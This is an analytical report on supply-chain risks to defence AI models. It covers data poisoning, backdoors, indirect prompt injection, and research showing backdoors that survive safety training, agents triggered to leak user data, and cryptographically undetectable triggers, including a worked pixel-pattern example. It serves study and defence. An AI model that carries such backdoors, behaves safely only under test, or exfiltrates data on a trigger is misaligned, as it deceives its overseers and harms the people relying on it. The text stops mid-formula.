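# Supply-chain integrity for defence AI models: backdoors, unverified updates and reliance on foreign-trained models

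## How an AI model reaches a defence network, and what can go wrong on the way

Supply-chain integrity for defence AI models means knowing that a model built, adapted or updated by someone else will behave as its military users expect and remain available to them. Attackers have long reached well-defended organisations by tampering with the software those organisations buy. AI adds a difficulty that comes from how developers make models.

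A model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the wanted ones. Nobody writes the weights by hand. An engineer can ask what a suspicious line of ordinary software is for, but a single weight has no purpose that anyone could look up. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), note that tampered training examples can therefore change a model without leaving obvious traces in it. They define model integrity as the state of a model free from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour.

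### How far armed forces already rely on commercial models

The largest known case is GenAI.mil, a portal that the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) opened in December 2025. It is meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

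Use grew quickly. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, the department's top AI officer claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These are officials' own figures, and they do not show how much work would stop if the portal closed. The portal also does not cover all of the department's AI use, because commercial models run on its classified systems too (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

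In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) named 26 companies for four-year contracts under Asgard, a programme to help land forces find and strike targets faster. The list in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* includes the American firms Anduril and Oracle, the German firm Helsing, and British firms such as QinetiQ and BT. It does not identify the models inside their products or who trained them. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found through a Freedom of Information request that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, so a British figure comparable to the Pentagon's would be hard to produce for at least that kind of work.

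A foreign-trained model is one trained by a developer under another state's jurisdiction, whether that state is an ally or a rival. ChatGPT is therefore a domestic product for the Pentagon but foreign-trained for the MoD, just as a Chinese model is. Britain's alliance with the United States affects how likely the US government is to interfere with the model, but it does not let British officials see more of the training data or give them a say in whether the service continues.

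### Two models on their way into service

This section uses two invented but ordinary examples. One is an image-recognition model that marks the frames of drone footage that show vehicles, by type. The other is a language model that helps headquarters staff find rules and draft papers. The US Army already runs a chatbot similar to the second, called Staff Sgt. Star, which answers recruiters' questions from a store of approved guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

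**Base training.** A developer trains an image model on millions of pictures, many of them from the web, or trains a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, also largely from the web. This produces a base model, which has general abilities but isn't specialised for any task. The developer can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, or keep them and offer a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's or a cloud firm's machines and which users reach over a network. Hugging Face, the main public library for published models, held over 2.5 million in February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's guest commentary for RUSI, *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*.

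**Fine-tuning.** A defence contractor downloads the image model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The data might be twenty thousand drone frames in which analysts have labelled the vehicles. For the staff assistant, it might be sample questions with good answers. By now at least two organisations and two bodies of data have shaped each model. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, from what data and base model, and who has changed it since.

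**Packaging.** The contractor bundles the weights with software that loads and runs them and with settings, such as how confident the model must be before a frame counts as showing a tank. To fit the image model onto a small computer in a vehicle, the contractor may also compress it, which alters the weights. The assistant comes with standing instructions, which the software places before every user's question, and with a library of documents from which the software fetches relevant passages. The software, settings, instructions and documents all affect the models' answers, although they are not part of the weights.

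The next stage is acceptance, when the ministry decides whether to take the product. In Britain, *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform on which suppliers run their models against defence tasks. The platform scores performance, reliability, robustness and security, and can handle up to 100 models at once. Fuller tests follow before deployment. In the United States, a system needs a formal security approval called an "authority to operate". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after months of security testing. The defence department is now trying out AI agents to do part of the approval paperwork, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

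Buyers can also ask about what they cannot test. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* explained that, under Pentagon guidance of October 2026, officials may request information on a language model's training, evaluations and safeguards. However, the guidance is aimed at factual accuracy and political neutrality rather than hidden behaviour. There is also pressure to adopt AI quickly. According to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce the British government set up in June 2026 to bring AI to the front line has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls.

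**Installation.** Military users often work on a closed network, which has no internet connection. An administrator carries the package across on a disk or sends it through a one-way link, then loads it. This is simple for an open-weight model, but a hosted model can serve a closed network only if the supplier places a copy in a data centre on that network. The closed network stops outsiders from sending the model commands. It does not remove behaviour already in the weights, and the image model still processes whatever the enemy puts in front of the camera.

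**Updates.** An unverified update is a change to a model, its instructions or its software that goes into use without anyone checking its origin and its effect on behaviour. The contractor retrains the image model when vehicles are repainted or winter comes, and sends a new file. The assistant changes more often, and more of its parts change, including its weights, instructions, document library and surrounding software. The ministry chooses when to switch versions if it runs a model on its own machines, but a supplier that hosts the model can replace the weights overnight, and the ministry receives no file to inspect. GenAI.mil already supported more than 100,000 custom agents (assistants that staff have set up for particular jobs) in July 2026, according to Edwards, and a change to a model would reach every agent that runs on it.

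### Five points of failure

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. An outsider can do this without the supplier's knowledge by publishing text or pictures where a developer is likely to collect them. In one experiment with language models, 250 documents were enough. ExecutiveGov relays a military example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in images later used to train a targeting system. Banerjee and Aarne note, however, that an outsider cannot control whether the material survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. They also describe a slower method for models that learn from users' ratings, in which attackers draw out bad answers and then rate them highly.

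A backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted in a model and hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. US intelligence programmes call it a Trojan. The trigger might be a phrase, a patch of colour in an image or a whole context, such as signs that the user works for a government. Outsiders can create a backdoor with poisoned data, but an employee of the supplier or contractor has a much better chance of success because he can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data. They judge states to be the most likely attackers and insiders to be moderately likely ones, based on motive and means rather than a count of cases. The supplier could also plant the backdoor as company policy or on its government's orders.

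*An altered file.* Between the contractor's office and the closed network, the package sits on servers and disks, where someone with access could tamper with it. A crude attack adds random noise to the weights. Developers would notice, because they record the model's error rate at each saved stage of training and the tampered copy would do visibly worse. A ministry that receives only the finished file has no such record to check against. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. The usual defence is a signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved the file and that it has not changed since.

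An update can change a model's behaviour by accident or through an attack, and the two can look alike. The contractor retrains the image model on snow scenes, and it becomes worse at spotting vehicles in woodland. The assistant's supplier revises its model to give shorter answers, and the answers lose the caveats that staff relied on. Neither change involves an attacker, but an attacker who reached the supplier could send their own version through the same channel. If the ministry tested the model only at acceptance, its results don't cover the updated version.

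A defence customer can lose a model supplier if the supplier goes bankrupt, refuses the customer's terms or falls under an export ban, or if the customer's own government excludes it. Supplier dependence means that losing or distrusting one supplier would stop or degrade a service. By September 2026, after a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers' models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

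Banerjee and Aarne think the market does a good job of protecting availability, the security term for keeping a system running, because outages cost companies money. That reasoning applies to technical outages, but not when a supplier and a government disagree over terms or a foreign government forbids the sale, because the company may then lose money by continuing to supply. A ministry can also depend on a supplier for the platform that runs a model. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Defence signs £400m sovereign cloud deal with Google* describes a contract for a computing platform, and any model the MoD ran there would need Google to keep the platform running.

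### Sabotage, subversion and faults that resemble a backdoor

IAPS divides attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model worse: less capable, less reliable or slower. Subversion makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne list three forms of subversion:

- A systematic political bias, which they think evaluators can find by asking enough questions on sensitive topics.
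- A basic backdoor, which is feasible now and can stay dormant while evaluators look.
- A "secret loyalty", in which a model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative and needs no trigger. They consider this beyond present models and possible in the near future, so it is a forecast.

One paper argues that sabotage is comparatively easy to catch because it shows up in performance tests. That is true of a model that is worse across the board. But the paper also gives the example of a backdoored drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage. This backdoor is close to sabotage because its effect is a loss of performance, yet a general performance test would miss it. Whether a fault shows all the time or only on a trigger therefore matters more to a tester than what the attacker wanted.

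A model can also go wrong, or reach unauthorised users, in ways unrelated to backdoors. The table compares these risks.

| What happens | Where the cause lies | Drone-footage model | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | In the model, by someone's design | Ignores any vehicle with a certain roof marking | Gives false figures when a certain phrase appears |
| Ordinary error | In the model, by nobody's design | Takes a tractor for a tank in fog | Misstates a regulation |
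| Input crafted to fool a sound model | In the input | Misses a tank under a pattern calculated to confuse it | Gives forbidden advice after a cleverly worded request |
| Instruction hidden in a document | In material the model reads while at work | Does not normally arise | Follows a line of text in a report that tells it to leave out a unit |
| Theft of weights | In the security of the store | An enemy obtains a copy | An enemy obtains a copy |

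The hidden instruction, also called indirect prompt injection, is the easiest to confuse with a backdoor, because in both cases text triggers behaviour that the user did not ask for. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs prior access to the model or its training data, and the trigger can be meaningless to a reader. A hidden instruction has to spell out what the model should do, but the attacker only needs the model to read a document that contains it. ExecutiveGov describes a demonstration in which such an instruction led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account, which a cleaner copy of the model's weights would not have prevented.

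Theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the original model unchanged. It can still help a thief prepare other attacks, since he can test crafted inputs on his copy for as long as he likes. Errors are harder to distinguish from tampering. If the drone model misses a truck, an analyst cannot tell from that frame alone whether the training data lacked such trucks or someone deliberately made the model miss them.

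### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether a model is "trusted" or "secure" depends on three separate questions: whether the file is the one the supplier released, whether the model behaves acceptably on every input that matters, and whether supply will continue. Officials and suppliers often use these words as if they described a single property.

If the signature on an AI staff assistant is valid, the ministry has exactly the file that the supplier released. But if the supplier unknowingly trained the model on web pages poisoned to create a backdoor, that file contains the backdoor and the signature is still valid. The supplier may also stop selling to the ministry a month later.

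Even if the drone-footage model behaves well in tests and in the field, it may not be the file the contractor released. An engineer may have compressed it along the way without telling anyone, though this has caused no harm so far. The contractor could also still go out of business.

This second question is also the hardest to answer with a yes, because nobody can test every input. If one natural frame in a million contained the trigger, a tester who ran 10,000 frames would have about a 99% chance of never seeing it. A careful attacker would choose a pattern that does not occur by chance, so testing more natural frames would not reveal it.

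Nobody can recall an open-weight model that is already on the ministry's own disks, so continuity of supply is assured, but the model might still be a doctored copy from an unofficial site or a faithful copy of a model with a backdoor. Current British policy mostly addresses continuity of supply. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, from December 2026, announced a £3.1 million contract under which the firm Arondite will let the armed forces exchange one supplier's model for another's without replacing the underlying systems. A second contract, for £2 million, will give government leading open-weight models on machines in the UK. Both should make it easier to cope with losing a supplier. However, hosting models in the UK does not change who trained them, and every exchange brings in a new set of weights whose origin and behaviour someone has to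 check.

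## Experiments that plant backdoors in models

Since 2017 researchers have planted backdoors in their own models to find out how much access an attacker would need and whether the model would pass a buyer's tests. In most of these experiments, they train one model on clean data and another on data that includes poisoned examples, then run both with and without the trigger. The two main figures they report are clean accuracy, which is how often the model does its proper job when the trigger is absent, and the attack success rate, which is how often it does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. An attacker needs both to be high, because a buyer would reject a model with low clean accuracy.

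### A road sign with a sticker on it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who downloads an image model, or pays someone else to train one, and accepts it if its accuracy on images the trainer has never seen reaches some minimum. The attacker must therefore deliver weights that meet this minimum on unseen clean images but give a different answer from an honestly trained model on any image containing the trigger. The user also decides the layout of the model's layers, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector and must fit it into the same weights that process ordinary images.

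The first trial used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 ways of making a model misread one digit as another. A model without a backdoor read 99.5% of clean digits correctly, and the backdoored models' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the pixel was present, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the time.

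The team then moved to photographs of American road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, their average accuracy ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. The model with the bomb trigger was about three points less accurate, which a buyer might have noticed if they had a clean model for comparison. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that a trigger added to training images by computer can also work as a physical object.

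In another test, closer to the fine-tuning of the drone-footage model, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model built on a base without a backdoor. When the signs carried the sticker, the first model's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the second's to 70.2%.

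The backdoor survived retraining but was weaker, as the sticker made errors more common but no longer produced one chosen error. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the researchers had amplified the trigger's effect. That version was also less accurate on clean signs, at 68.3%. The retraining favoured the attacker because it replaced only the model's last layers, as was common in 2017, and left the earlier ones as the attacker had made them.

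### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Researchers used to measure how much text an outsider would need to poison a large language model as a share of its training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that 0.1% was enough. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers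 mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

The study measured gibberish by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the work show that, with 250 documents, the backdoor appeared latest and was weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

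The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training text, and how many an attacker would have needed if the attack had required a constant 0.1% of that text.

| Size of model (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
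| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, this is roughly one poisoned token in every 620,000. If attackers needed to poison a constant share of the training data, developers would become safer simply by training on more text, because attackers would have to write more documents. Since the number needed is nearly constant, the attacker writes the same 250 documents whatever the size of the model, while the developer has more text to search for them. One person could write 250 documents, but 155,000 would take an organisation or a lot of automation.

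Anthropic adds that the number of documents was rarely an attacker's main difficulty. Getting a particular page into the training set is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make it longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which many developers train on.

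The team varied the experiment to see whether the result depended on the gibberish. They taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would answer harmful requests it normally refused if the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. For a defence contractor, this suggests that adding clean data is a poor way to dilute poisoned data already present.

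These experiments do not show how many documents it would take to poison the models that headquarters staff use. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. The backdoors planted in the main body of training text only made models produce gibberish or switch languages. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Banerjee and Aarne write that the results suggest a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

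The kind of behaviour a backdoor triggers also matters to a military user. A staff assistant that suddenly writes gibberish is unusable, but the user can see the fault at once. A false figure in a well-written paragraph would do more damage, but the experiments do not show that 250 documents could produce one.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a base model is of little use to an attacker if fine-tuning removes it. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), the best-known early test of this, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. In some cases adversarial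 training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Souly and colleagues caution against applying this finding to every backdoor. Hubinger's team found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it had not planted them during base training. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to work out a rule.

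Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested backdoors in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The backdoor was designed to make the agent send the user's private information to an outside server when it read a harmless-looking trigger text, and then carry on with its task. The team used two standard sets of test tasks, one in which the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline and one in which it navigates websites.

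Planting the backdoor in the shop agent took little data. With 100 poisoned records added to about 4,000 clean ones, the trigger worked in 97% of tasks. With 80 it worked in about 1%, and with 40 it never worked. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned records, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion did so in more than 99%.

The researchers then simulated an unsuspecting developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. For the customer-service agent, they used clean data sets of three sizes to see whether more data would help. The table also includes two other kinds of training, LoRA and reinforcement learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt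 tasks and rewards it for success.

| Agent | Later training on clean material | How often the trigger still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples | More than 90% of tasks |
| Customer service | LoRA fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 examples | 100% |
| Customer service | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, three rounds | 99.6%, from 99.7% before |
| Web browsing | Fine-tuning on a clean version of the data used for poisoning | 100% |

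Reinforcement learning did not help because the reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and a leak did not prevent that. Over those three rounds, the agent's task completion rate rose from about 35% to 45%, so its owner would have seen performance improve even though the backdoor was still intact.

These survival rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Before the clean fine-tuning, poisoned examples made up half of the customer-service agent's training data and a quarter of the web agent's, which would make the backdoors unusually strong. The clean fine-tuning of the customer-service agent was also gentle, with weight adjustments a tenth as large as those used to plant the backdoor and two passes through the data instead of five. Only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks used to test the agent, and the rest were general tool-use exercises.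 The web result is stronger evidence, because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data and covered the same kind of work. The tests show that a contractor cannot rely on ordinary fine-tuning to clean a model, but they leave open whether a determined attempt to remove the backdoor would succeed.

A buyer would have had trouble noticing these backdoors from the agents' performance. Without fine-tuning, the model with 7 billion parameters completed about 23% of the shop tasks. Clean fine-tuning raised this to about 42%, and poisoned fine-tuning to between 35% and 39%, depending on the amount of poison. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned agents as matching the clean ones, which slightly overstates the similarity. But the gap was not much larger than the measurement uncertainty, and a buyer could have seen it only by comparing the poisoned model with a cleanly fine-tuned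 version. Buyers without that version would have seen a clear improvement over the original model.

### A defence that flagged nearly everything

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a defence called Watch the Weights, which examines a model's weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It then runs clean examples through the fine-tuned model and records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions. The defence flags any later input that produces activity outside the range recorded for the clean examples.

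The defence caught every malicious case in both sets of tasks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. If staff gave an assistant 1,000 tasks in a day and one contained a trigger, they would receive about 970 alarms at the customer-service rate, only one of them real. At the web rate, every task would raise an alarm, so the alarms would not help staff identify the malicious one.

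The researchers blame the false alarms on the examples they used to define normal behaviour. Most of the customer-service examples were general tool-use exercises, so genuine airline tasks looked unusual by comparison. A ministry with clean examples of its own daily work might get fewer false alarms. The result also covers only one method on two sets of tasks, whereas TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, tested detectors on many more models.

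Screening the training data did not work much better. The team gave its poisoned records to four guardrail models, which developers use to spot harmful content. On the web records, the best detection rate was 7.5%, and the model that achieved it also flagged 9.3% of clean records. The poisoned records contained little for such a filter to recognise, because the trigger was ordinary text and agents routinely send data to servers for good reasons. Whether sending the data is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

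### Backdoors that arrive through another model's output

In the experiments so far, someone put poisoned examples directly into the training data or released a poisoned model. Developers now also train models on the output of other models, because human examples are expensive, and this gives attackers another way to plant a backdoor. Often, a strong "teacher" model performs tasks and a cheaper "student" model learns from a record of the teacher's actions.

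Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in web pages and tool replies that a teacher agent would come across while gathering training examples for a student model. Sometimes the teacher followed the instructions and leaked data, and the record of this became part of the student's training data. When the trained student was shown the same instructions, it followed them in 100% of customer-service tasks and about 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without that training. A hidden instruction normally works once and only on the model that reads it, but here it created a lasting weakness in another model. The attacker needed no access to the training data, only control of something the teacher would read. Because the instructions were in plain text, one of the four guardrail models caught 69% of the poisoned web records without flagging any clean ones. The records it missed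 would still have outnumbered the 225 that the researchers found were needed to affect the web agent at all.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes took on the obsession, although the training data contained no reference to cats. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open-weight model from the Qwen family. Another group later reproduced it in Google's Gemma.

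Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. A plausible explanation is that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's particular weights, which only a student with nearly the same weights can pick up. If so, a contractor who trains a model on the output of an unrelated model faces little risk of this kind. The risk is greater when both models come from the same family, and reading the training data would not reveal it.

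Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning rather than to training on model output as such. The study used open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause of the effect in OpenAI's models is harder to establish. The trait in the example, a fondness for cats, was also harmless and openly given to the teacher by the researchers, which makes it very different from a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

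*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have also trained open-weight models that covertly favour a chosen party, and that audits using only questions and answers fail to detect them.

### Satellite and radar images

Experiments on road signs are a poor guide to models that identify tanks from above, because satellite and radar images differ from ordinary photographs in scale, angle and noise. Researchers have therefore also tested backdoors on such images. In the peer-reviewed journal *Information Sciences*, Runfola and colleagues examined how susceptible models trained on satellite images are to backdoors. Dräger and colleagues followed with *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), which aimed to make the trigger harder for a person to see.

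According to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), Dräger's team also attacked models that label every part of an image, for example as road, building or water. The drone-footage model performs a similar task when it locates a vehicle in the frame. A backdoor in such a model could change the label of one area and leave the rest of the picture correct, which would make the error look like an isolated accident.

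The work closest to a weapon system concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) tested backdoors on two collections of radar images, one of ships and the other, MSTAR, of military ground vehicles. MSTAR has long been the standard test for recognising targets by radar. The experiment used federated learning, in which several parties train one model together, each keeping its own data and sending only its changes to the weights. Allied forces might choose this arrangement to avoid exchanging imagery, but a dishonest or hacked partner could then plant a backdoor without showing anyone its data.

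The paper's main purpose was to defend against backdoors. Its system tracks how each partner's contributions behave across training rounds and gives suspicious ones less weight. In the paper's tests, it achieved higher accuracy on clean images and a lower attack success rate than earlier defences for this kind of training, so the backdoors still had some success against those earlier defences. The attack has therefore worked on images of the kind of target that armed forces want to recognise, and the military case does not rest only on an analogy with road signs.

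These image collections are benchmarks, not live sensor feeds. On a battlefield, the attacker would have to get the trigger onto a real vehicle and keep it visible through mud, camouflage and changes of angle. There is some evidence that physical triggers work with ordinary cameras. Besides the Post-it note, the survey describes an experiment by Doan and colleagues in which a sticker made a driving model classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. This evidence may not apply to radar, because a mark that is plain to a camera may hardly affect the radar echo.

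### From feasibility to likelihood

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the trigger and decided what went into the training data or the pages it came from. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack can work, but it does not show how likely a ministry is to receive a backdoored model. For that to happen and do harm, someone has to attempt the attack, the poisoned material has to get into training, the backdoor has to form and survive, and the trigger has to reach the model in service. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The experiments measure the third step, while the researchers arrange the others. A 99% success rate is therefore almost no guide to the overall risk if the chance of an attempt, or of getting past a developer's filters, is unknown.

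How closely the experiments resemble a real attack depends on the attacker. A hostile supplier would control the training data, as the researchers did, so the main unknown is whether it would try to plant a backdoor. An outsider would have to get poisoned data through the developer's collection and filtering, a step the researchers mostly skipped. At least one outsider, a security researcher, has publicly claimed to have poisoned the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public code.

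The researchers could also calculate an attack success rate because they knew which sticker or phrase would trigger the backdoor. A ministry that receives a finished model would have to find the trigger first. Until then, it can measure only the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which a well-made backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical test will reveal.

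## What mathematics says about hiding and removing backdoors

If a tester searches a model for a backdoor and finds nothing, either the model is clean or the search was too weak. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors every practical search is too weak. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. A ministry that buys a model from a contractor is in the same position as the bank.

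### A hidden check in a yes-or-no classifier

The trainer takes an honest classifier and adds a check that runs beside it. If an input passes the check, the altered model gives whatever answer the attacker has written into the input. Otherwise, it gives the honest classifier's answer.

Suppose a tiny classifier decides whether a patch of nine pixels, each black (0) or white (1), shows a vehicle. To plant a backdoor, the trainer divides the first eight pixels into four pairs and picks a secret pattern: the number of white pixels must be odd in the first pair, even in the second, even in the third and odd in the fourth. When a patch fits the pattern, the altered model's answer depends only on the ninth pixel. It outputs "vehicle" if that pixel is white and "no vehicle" if it is black.

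The patch 01 11 10 00 1 shows a vehicle, and the honest classifier labels it correctly. Its pairs are odd, even, odd and even, so the last two do not fit the pattern. The attacker flips one pixel in each of them and turns the ninth pixel black, which gives 01 11 00 01 0. With only these three pixels changed, the model now outputs "no vehicle".

A tester would soon discover this backdoor, because one random patch in 16 fits the pattern. But each extra group of pixels halves that chance. With 128 groups, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one that fits.

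Anyone who reads the network can find the pattern in this simple version, and anyone who collects enough doctored inputs can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, which marks an input, not a model file. The trainer creates two linked keys and keeps the signing key, which turns any message into a signature valid only for that message. He builds the other key into the model, where it can confirm that a signature is valid but cannot help anyone make one.

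The altered model divides each input into content, one bit for the answer the attacker wants, and a string of bits that might be a signature. If the signature is valid for the content and that answer, the model gives the attacker's answer; otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. To hide a vehicle in a drone frame, the attacker would sign the frame's content together with "no vehicle" and write the signature into the lowest-order bits of some pixel values. An analyst would see no difference, because a common type of signature has only 512 bits and a high-definition colour frame has about 6.2 million values.

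The honest and altered models can disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To tell the models apart by testing, someone without the signing key would have to find such an input, which would mean forging a signature. Signature schemes are designed to make that infeasible. The result holds for every kind of classifier, even if the tester has the honest model to compare with. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

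Captured triggers don't help the defender much either. Someone who has seen a hundred doctored frames still cannot make another, because each signature fits only its own frame. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training, because the new examples contain no valid signatures and so never set off the check.

The attack is harder to carry out on a battlefield than in theory because the signature bits have to reach the model intact. An enemy who paints a vehicle cannot control the lowest-order bits of a camera image, so he would need access to the digital frame between the camera and the model. Copying a text file preserves its exact characters, so the staff assistant would be an easier target for this type of backdoor. According to the 2022 paper, error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could make the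 trigger tolerate some noise. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, in which the signature check added considerable computing overhead.

### When the tester can read the weights

A buyer who holds the weights can look for the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, and they accept that someone who reads the network may realise it has a backdoor, although that person still could not trigger it. A ministry that uses a hosted model can only send it queries, so the signature result applies in full to hosted classifiers.

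For testers who can read everything, the team has a narrower proof. It covers random Fourier features, a training method from 2007 that produces a network with a single hidden layer. The network computes:

answer = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

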